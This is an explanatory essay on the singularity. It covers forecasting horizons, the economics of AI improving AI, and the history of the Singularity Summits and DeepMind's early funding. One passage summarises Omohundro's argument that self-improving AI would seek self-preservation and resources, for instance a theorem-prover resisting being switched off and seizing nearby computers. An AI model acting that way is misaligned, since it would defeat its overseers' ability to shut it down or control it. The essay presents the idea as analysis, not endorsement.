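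This is a forecast about a greater mind. Vinge is confident about the result without knowing what the advice would be, just as a spectator is confident that Deep Blue will win. His best argument that people will lose control therefore depends on the kind of foresight that his strongest statements rule out. His more hopeful remark that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" depends on it too, because if the broad outcome were unforeseeable, nobody would have any reason to prefer one set of initial conditions to another.

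### A date or a moving distance

Hanson (1998) also pointed out that prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks. Anyone who believes in a horizon therefore has to show that predicting past a particular date is harder than predicting the same distance ahead at other times.

A farmer in the year 1000 could not predict next year's harvest, but he could say with some confidence that his great-grandchildren would plough with animals and fear hunger. Kurzweil observes that people then expected the future to resemble the present and were right, because progress was too slow to notice. The farmer could not have foreseen antibiotics or the Internet because they were a thousand years away, even though no superhuman intelligence was involved.

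A horizon like the farmer's moves along with the person looking. Kelly takes a similar view of the singularity as a whole. He still called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us" when he reposted his essay from The Technium in 2026. He also thinks people inside such a transition cannot see it, and imagines a caveman trying to convince his friends that they have just begun to talk.

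The latest date that forecasters can foresee can move later even as the number of years they can see ahead shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters in 2000 could see 12.5 years ahead. If the pace of change doubles every decade, as Kurzweil holds, that period contains 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The table shows how far ahead forecasters could see in later years if the distance stayed at 12.5 years, if it always covered the same amount of change, or if nobody could see past 2045.

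| Forecast made in | Fixed distance | Fixed amount of change | Fixed date of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.5 years | 12.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 2026 | 12.5 years | 3.0 years | 12.5 years |
| 2035 | 12.5 years | 1.7 years | 10 years |
| 2045 | 12.5 years | 0.9 years | 0 |

Accelerating change would steadily shorten people's foresight but never eliminate it. A fixed date would not affect foresight until the early 2030s, and would then shorten it by a year every year. The middle column is also awkward for Kurzweil, because it implies that 2045 was much too distant to foresee when he chose it. He would presumably answer that smooth trends let him predict further through periods of change than other people can.

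Even if the singularity had a fixed date, the future might not become impossible to foresee for everyone at that point. Vinge told Orban's readers about meeting Moravec in 1982, who agreed with his ideas but objected to the word "singularity". Moravec thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to someone taking part, and said, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that the horizon might not matter if people become smarter along the way. The Long Now Foundation has a bleaker version, in which some people follow new technology past the horizon while others fall behind and can no longer see where it is going.

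### Measuring how far ahead people can see

Vinge suggested several signs that the singularity was getting closer, including the automation of increasingly high-level work and the faster spread of radical ideas. He thought the time an idea took to catch on had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. These would be signs of rapid change, but people can sometimes predict rapid change quite well.

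A better test would measure foresight directly. Each year, researchers could ask good forecasters to predict a fixed set of quantities, such as employment, energy prices and life expectancy, for several future dates. They would compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, for instance that each quantity will stay the same or continue its recent trend. The horizon is how far ahead the forecasters can predict before they stop beating the baseline. If it shrank year after year, that would be good evidence that the future was becoming harder to foresee.

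Meteorologists already measure how far ahead their forecasts are useful. According to AI Impacts, weather simulations that look more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. This horizon has moved outwards as simulations have improved, so a prediction horizon can recede even when an ultimate limit exists.

Forecasts about AI provide some related evidence. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 study, found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. That finding is about when people expected AI to arrive, not how accurately they could forecast, and several groups have recently moved their dates much closer. Armstrong's panels gave Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions lower marks than his ten-year ones, but longer forecasts would be expected to do worse at any time in history. Showing that the limit of foresight is getting closer would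 require comparing the accuracy of forecasts of the same length made in different decades.

Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed, so researchers running the proposed test would have to rely mainly on forecasts of a few months to two years. These would reveal a horizon only when it was already close. Researchers would also need to rule out other causes of failed forecasts, such as wars and pandemics. If AI were responsible, forecasts should fail first in fields where AI makes most of the decisions and hold up longer in fields where it is barely used.

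## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Vinge expected minds greater than ours to make the future unforeseeable, and Kurzweil expects machines to keep technology accelerating after people can no longer follow it. Both predictions need a process that produces such machines, and the argument for an intelligence explosion describes one in which AI repeatedly improves AI. Better AI speeds up the work, but each improvement may also be harder to make than the last. Researchers have begun to estimate which effect is stronger, and so far their results conflict.

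### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The claim about design follows from his definition of such a machine, but the conclusion does not follow from that claim, because he left out how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design. A machine could outdo every human engineer and still need a century to find the next improvement.

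In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in steps, so that a critic has to choose which one to reject. He uses "AI" for AI of human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
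3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years, so the explosion he describes could be much slower than the one people in the AI industry now discuss. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others, such as a war, a legal ban or a lack of interest.

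Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that the brain is a kind of machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so people who understand something about intelligence should be able to produce it too. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) rejects the conclusion but grants this premise for the sake of argument.

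The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it offers no obvious way to go further. The premise requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Training language models looks extendible, since developers have built better models for years by using more computing power, more data and better algorithms.

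### The premise that carries the weight

The third premise is that AI slightly above the human level will lead to AI far above it. Chalmers supports this with a "proportionality thesis" that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it becomes proportionately better at designing other intelligent systems.

The outcome of this process depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows a thousandfold after 73 generations. If each gain is instead nine-tenths as large as the last (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), every machine still designs a better one, as Good described, but capability never reaches 2.7 times its starting level.

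An intelligence explosion also requires short generations. At 10 percent a year, a thousandfold gain takes 73 years, which is comparable to fast economic growth. If each generation improves on the last by the same proportion, capability compounds at a steady rate. That rate rises only if generations get shorter or the proportional gains get larger.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing helped to create the computer, while the average person would have created nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example covers only the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall.

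Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If Chalmers restated the thesis in terms of design ability alone, the example would still fail, because Turing's machines could not design anything.

These objections leave the thesis unsupported but do not show that it is false. Determining whether it is true requires data on how much harder each improvement is to make than the last.

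### A model of AI improving AI

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) applies it to AI software, meaning algorithms, data and code. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a better program can be used almost at once, while better chips first have to be made in factories.

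Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for simplicity by how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let E be research effort. Leaving out constants, the model is:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress when λ is 1, but has less effect when λ is lower because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, meaning how much more effort each further one percent of improvement takes as the software gets better.

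While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, every improvement in software also enlarges the workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, which is the number of times research output doubles when total research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress stays exponential.

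The reason can be seen in an example where λ is 1 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a year. If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, times as much research as the previous one. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so the work takes about 79 percent as long (1.59/2). If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes about 35 percent longer.

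| Doubling of software | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Fourth | 6.0 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Tenth | 1.5 months | 12 months | 174 months |
| All ten together | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

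Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Even with r at 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about 64 times as much research as the first, but progress still accelerates because the workforce has grown 512-fold. With r at 0.7, AI keeps improving itself for as long as it runs, but each improvement takes longer than the last, so recursive self-improvement doesn't lead to an explosion.

The table assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the feedback is weaker, because better software enlarges only the AI part of the workforce. If AI and people are interchangeable and the number of people stays fixed, progress accelerates by itself only when r multiplied by AI's share of the effort is above 1. AI has to supply more than two-thirds of the effort if r is 1.5, and more than five-sixths if r is 1.2. If r is 0.7, no share is enough.

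Full automation would greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, per day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work with an eight-hour time limit. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

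### Estimates of r

The longest good record of research productivity comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that chips kept up with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad treats this as a prime example of falling research productivity and adds others. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

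Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort increased eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. That puts r at around 5, well above the threshold of 1. Falling research productivity therefore rules out an explosion only if productivity falls faster than the workforce grows.

But the chip figure overstates what AI researchers could do without more equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's group measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. A software explosion would add only researchers, and the return on researchers alone is lower.

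For AI software, the estimates are closer to 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI, compares software progress in three fields with the number of papers published in each. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent credible interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error) both extend well below 1.

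Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use techniques from computer vision, for example, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved the models. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r roughly 0.96, just below the threshold for an explosion.

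This method has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out useful research done elsewhere. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If so, total effort has too, and the true r is higher than this method estimates.

The research group Forethought simulated what such numbers would imply in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation holds computing power constant, assumes AI does all the research, and starts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The study estimates about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. These percentages mostly reflect how much weight the modellers gave to each value of r, so they are better read as informed guesses than as measurements.

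Chan and colleagues average the three estimates based on papers and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and within about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

That calculation uses an average λ of 1.4, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With the same r and a λ of 1, the 17 months become about 23. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on λ as well as r, though the difference here is modest.

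All these estimates could be biased. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover, and some software improvements work well only on large systems. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may therefore have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, which would make them too low. The size of either error is hard to determine from published data.

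In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the whole loop as it operates now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three numbers: the return on research, the effect of AI's ability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI's ability. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Their first number is about 1 and their third is about 6.5, measured on an index of AI capabilities, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5). Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent, which makes the product about 0.6. They think the figure has been rising.

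### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad's broadest objection is that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. He attacks the extraordinary hypothesis that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, after a long period of exponential or even faster growth. Estimates that leave open whether r is above or below 1 come nowhere near proving this hypothesis.

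Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion if AI compresses years of progress into months or less. This claim needs less evidence than the claim that there will be a singularity in Thorstad's sense, because the rapid progress could stop with AI still well short of one. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Ten years of AI progress in one year might be such a jump on his scale, but it would still matter enormously to everyone living through it.

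He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the power of the hardware it runs on. Computing power for chess programs has grown exponentially, but their ratings have risen only linearly. Protein folding and weather prediction show the same pattern. If this pattern holds for intelligence in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

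Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows a problem with using chess this way. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year is therefore improving exponentially in its odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, and the same choice arises with every measure of intelligence.

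The growth model partly avoids this difficulty because it counts researchers. If new software lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, the research workforce has doubled, whatever that means for intelligence. But Ord observes that the model then describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Thorstad is right that defenders of the hypothesis still need to explain how much more a smarter researcher would contribute. The answer could support the hypothesis, since many mediocre researchers may never match one genius.

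### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers have to test a new algorithm before adopting it, and tests use a great deal of computing power. If the number of researchers doubles while the supply of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as much computing power for experiments.

Under a common assumption, Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling only the number of researchers multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of just 26 percent. The effective value of r is then a third of the original estimate.

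| Basis of the estimate | r | r with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Papers, lowest of the three fields | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | about 0.96 | about 0.3 |

Every figure in the last column is below 1. Even the highest estimate would stay above 1 only if computing accounted for less than about 47 percent of research effort, and Ho and Whitfill guess that its share is between 59 and 75 percent. This is the best evidence against a software explosion, but it depends on that guess and on the assumption that the share stays the same when millions of AI researchers compete for the same chips.

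The share might rise, depending on how well thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that an explosion requires the two to be good substitutes. If they are not, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a formula that economists often use. Under that formula, if the two inputs depend moderately on each other, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

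The cap of 30 is very sensitive to how much the two inputs depend on each other. When they have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(1/d), where d measures that dependence. Davidson's example sets d at 0.2, which gives 32. The maximum would be 1,024 if d were 0.1 and 2 if d were 1. Nobody has a reliable estimate of d for AI research, but even a cap of 30 would allow a year's progress in under two weeks.

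Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how replaceable computing is, using data from AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but may be possible if small experiments remain informative. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, and AI might get better at this. But some ideas work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large systems but fairly small gains in small ones, so someone who tested it only on small systems might have underestimated it.

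More efficient software does not automatically solve the problem. It makes each experiment cheaper, but it also lets developers make the next frontier model larger for the same money. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the saving disappears.

Experiments also take time. A major training run can last three months or more, and researchers must wait for the final result however many of them there are. Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the "generation time". He proves that if it has any minimum above zero, growth can be faster than exponential for a while but can't become infinite in a finite time. For example, if each generation doubled AI's ability and none took less than three months, ability would grow 16-fold a year at most.

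Some loops are far shorter than three months. An AI can redesign the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, or improve a finished model with further training. Ord expects these quick improvements to run out soon if nothing else changes. In his plausible scenario for an explosion, growth starts as an exponential at human speed and accelerates as AI shortens the loop. It then settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off.

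Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up the whole process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit but not the last tenth, the work goes at most ten times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speedup is what Chan and colleagues need to fit a year's progress into five weeks. A slow step limits the explosion, but the limit is low only if the step is a large part of the work and AI cannot shrink it. Cunningham and colleagues expect something in between, with "growth spurts" as AI rapidly improves one part of the process and is then held back by another.

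### Limits to what intelligence can do

Any intelligence explosion must end, because as software approaches the limits set by physics and mathematics, further gains run out and r falls below 1. Thorstad stresses the limits of hardware, noting that transistors are already only about ten atoms across and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits constrain a software-based explosion less, because it can begin on existing chips.

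Nobody knows how much further AI software can improve. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. People also learn a language from far fewer words than a language model does, so much more efficient learning is possible, at least in brains. Both facts suggest that the limit is well above today's software, but they do not show whether AI researchers could reach it quickly.

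Ord lists several obstacles that could stop an explosion earlier. Even the best neural networks may use a chip far less effectively than is possible. Training data may lack things that people rarely write down. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts about the world. An explosion could therefore produce AI that is superhuman in some respects but still far from the limits of intelligence.

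It could also produce AI that is superhuman mainly at improving AI. Models learn fastest where a program can check their answers, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research. Biology gives slower and noisier feedback. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow abilities, so algorithms might improve faster and faster while AI's ability to run a business or plan a drug trial improved at its usual pace.

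Davidson and other supporters can reply that AI research is fairly broad work. A good researcher has to choose problems, read evidence critically and know when a promising result is a fluke, and those skills are useful in biology too. This reply seems right for an AI that does the whole job, but it is less convincing for one that tries millions of small changes and keeps whichever raises a score.

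### What "an explosion is underway" would have to mean

People who say that self-improvement has begun may mean very different things. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some people, including Musk, use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which AI's abilities help improve AI. By that definition, it began years ago. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as ability becoming infinite in finite time, which is unlikely in any real system.

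Chan and colleagues' definition, years of progress in months or less, is more useful for recognising an explosion afterwards. To say that one is already underway, a speaker needs all of the following to be true:

- AI does a large share of AI research.
- AI progress is faster as a result.
- The speed-up itself keeps growing, even without more people or chips.

AI's share of research is easy to overstate because writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes up 40 percent of a research team's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the team works at most 1.7 times as fast. A good measure of AI's share would also include choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

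Showing that AI has sped up progress requires a comparison with how fast progress would have been without its help. AI companies have been rapidly adding chips and staff, either of which could speed up progress on its own. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point using a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. Progress can be very fast whether the number is above or below 1, but each improvement leads to a larger total effect over later generations of AI only if it is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below.

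An intelligence explosion differs from a useful new tool in that the speed-up keeps growing. If AI doubles the pace of research this year and still only doubles it three years from now, progress is faster but has not exploded. If the multiplier instead rises from two to four to eight while chips and staff are held constant, improvements in AI are speeding up further improvements.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. But *Recursive Criticality* finds that the self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate, so an explosion could also begin unnoticed. Its first months might look much like a good year for AI research, and someone who announced it then could be right without yet having the evidence.

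## The Singularity Summit and the organisations behind it

In the 1990s, the people who took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously mostly discussed it on mailing lists in their spare time. Over the next decade they founded an institute to bring it about, a conference to publicise it and a school to teach business leaders about it. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met their first big investor through the conference.

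### From mailing lists to an institute

The Extropians list, where Hal Finney compared people with butterflies and cockroaches, belonged to a movement that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. Its name comes from "extropy", a word invented as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. Globaia lists some of the movement's principles, which gave members little reason to want a singularity delayed: growth, intelligence and lifespan have no natural limit, progress is a duty, and free individuals and markets should steer the future instead of governments.

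The word "Singularitarian" comes from the same circle. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, defined it in 1991 as anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity, but it soon came to mean an activist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity" at 17, started a mailing list for Singularitarians in 1999. In "The Singularitarian Principles", published on 1 January 2000, he described the singularity as a possible and beneficial secular event that its supporters should work towards. Kurzweil later defined a Singularitarian more loosely, as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

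In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would stay good for people as it rewrote itself. The Institute's original plan was therefore to set off an intelligence explosion. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting his team to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team did not come close. It spent about two years on Flare, a programming language for AI, and cancelled it in 2003.

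The Institute's fortunes improved after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who then ran a hedge fund, led a fundraising drive that matched up to $100,000 in donations. He joined the Institute's board of advisers in February 2006, and the first Singularity Summit took place three months later.

### Seven Summits

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers, hosted the 2006 event. The six co-sponsors included the Institute, Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, as listed in the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Admission was free, and the hall had room for about 1,800 people, according to an events listing by michaelroyames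 (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford*.

It is not entirely clear whose idea the Summit was. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the Institute the driving force behind it, but the Institute's own director, Tyler Emerson, wrote in to say that this was a Stanford event. *Singularity Summit*, a page the Institute published under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. The Institute ran the later Summits itself.

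| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford | Ray Kurzweil; Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist; Nick Bostrom, philosopher |
| September 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, roboticist; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research |
| October 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge; John Horgan, science journalist; Justin Rattner of Intel |
| October 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, philosopher; Stephen Wolfram, creator of Mathematica |
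| August 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of DeepMind; James Randi, professional sceptic |
| October 2011 | New York | Jaan Tallinn, co-creator of Skype; Tyler Cowen, economist |
| October 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman, psychologist; Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist; Vinge again |

About 600 people attended the Singularity Summit in 2007. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, an article for Forbes, that more than 800 came in 2009, paying $498 for a weekend ticket. By the end of 2012, the Institute was claiming about 1,000 attendees in a notice for a talk at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. This was respectable attendance for a conference on a subject that most AI researchers then avoided, though too small for a mass movement.

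The organisers invited critics. The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave a talk, "Being good enough", by video link in 2006. Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008, and Mitchell spoke in 2012 on "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". The range of political views was narrower. Before the first Summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines, and he named the sociologist James Hughes as the obvious choice. Hughes spoke the following year and suggested that if AI proved as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own it.

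### What the speakers argued

Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was the best-known sceptic at Stanford. He used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers, according to *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), an attendee's blog post. Another attendee, in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, and added that there did not seem to be much science in it so far. This criticism was fair, because Kurzweil had trend curves but nobody had yet estimated the returns to AI research, on which the argument for an intelligence explosion depends. Hofstadter's doubts about AI did not last, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* records.

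In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reports that Norvig began at the 2007 Summit by comparing Google with an archive from a 1986 Arthur C. Clarke novel. Clarke's archive, set 1,500 years in the future, held a few billion pages and served one user at a time. Twenty years after the novel, Google held tens of billions of pages and served tens of thousands of users at once. But Norvig also pointed out that the world economy had grown by a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century and that life expectancy was not accelerating either.

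Kurzweil replied that he mainly forecast acceleration in information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new iMac cost $1,149 and was far more capable. Faulty price statistics might hide some growth in output, but they cannot distort life expectancy figures, which are not measured in dollars.

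The most influential talk that year was probably the one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He wanted to describe the nature of self-improving AI, "nature" as in "human nature" (Omohundro, 2007, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*). He argued that such systems would come to behave like the perfectly rational agents in economics textbooks, and that they would have four drives whatever their designers had intended:

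- efficiency, because waste leaves less for the goal;
- self-preservation, because a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal;
- acquisition, because most goals are easier with more resources;
- creativity, because new methods may work better than old ones.

A program whose only goal is to prove theorems could become a problem without any malice, because it can prove none after someone switches it off and could prove more if it took over nearby computers. Bailey concluded that a relentless maximiser of this kind would probably not be friendly to people. Omohundro proposed teaching AI our highest values, such as love and compassion, though that leaves open how to do it. The argument depends on the assumption that self-improvement produces consistent, goal-directed agents, and an AI without stable goals might not have these drives. It still gave people who worried about AI a more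 precise concern than a fear of evil robots.

### Under way or still to come

Writers sometimes cite the Summits as early announcements that the singularity had begun. The programmes and the reports of the talks show something else.

The 2006 programme called the singularity a "hypothesized" event horizon, and the press release described superintelligence as arriving "over the coming decades". Kurzweil's statement in the release begins "The Singularity will be a future period". In 2007 the boldest forecaster Bailey heard was Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, who thought AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. This turned out to be far too soon. *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007) called superhuman machine minds very likely "in the coming fifty years". *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008) reports that the economist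 James Miller talked that year about how people would behave once they expected a transformed world in 20 or 30 years. In 2009 Thiel told the audience that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to come, which suggests he did not think it had already started.

Brooks came nearest to saying that an intelligence explosion had begun. He called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* interpreted this as a gradual change. According to the partial transcript by goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, Brooks objected to Hollywood's habit of adding one superintelligent machine to today's world. He expected household robots and brain implants to change people first, so that by the time an artificial general intelligence appeared there might be no clear line between "us" and "them", and people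 might not notice the turning point. He thought the change would be hard to date, but he spoke of *when* such an intelligence appears, which places it in the future, as everyone else did.

MIRI lists the titles of nearly every talk from the seven Summits, and none of them refers to a singularity in progress. The closest are "Collective intelligence and the emerging global brain" (2008) and "Social Singularity: transitioning from civilization 1.0 to 2.0" (2011), which seem to be about networks and societies. A speaker may still have made the claim during a talk. The confusion probably comes from Kurzweil, who spoke in 2008 and 2009 about the exponential growth of information technology. That growth was already under way, but he still put the singularity in the future.

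### DeepMind and the other links to AI companies

Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience when he spoke at the 2010 Summit. Two days earlier he had explained his plan in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, such as those that take it from seeing things to forming abstract concepts, and then implement them in whatever way suited silicon. He thought copying the brain cell by cell was at least 50 years away from producing general intelligence. Kurzweil also started from the brain, but he favoured scanning it in detail.

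He had also come to find money. According to *Book Review*, a newsletter article about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house with a prepared opening. He talked about the bishop and the knight, chess pieces of equal value but quite different strengths, as Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) reports. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million.

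The Summit's part in DeepMind's funding is well documented, but it was limited to an introduction. Hassabis had settled on his research plan years before, and he still had to persuade Thiel. DeepMind might have found its money elsewhere, but few investors in 2010 would have listened to a pitch for general intelligence, and Thiel liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby, on LessWrong, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn, who donated to the Institute and spoke at two Summits, also invested. He has since clarified that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent.

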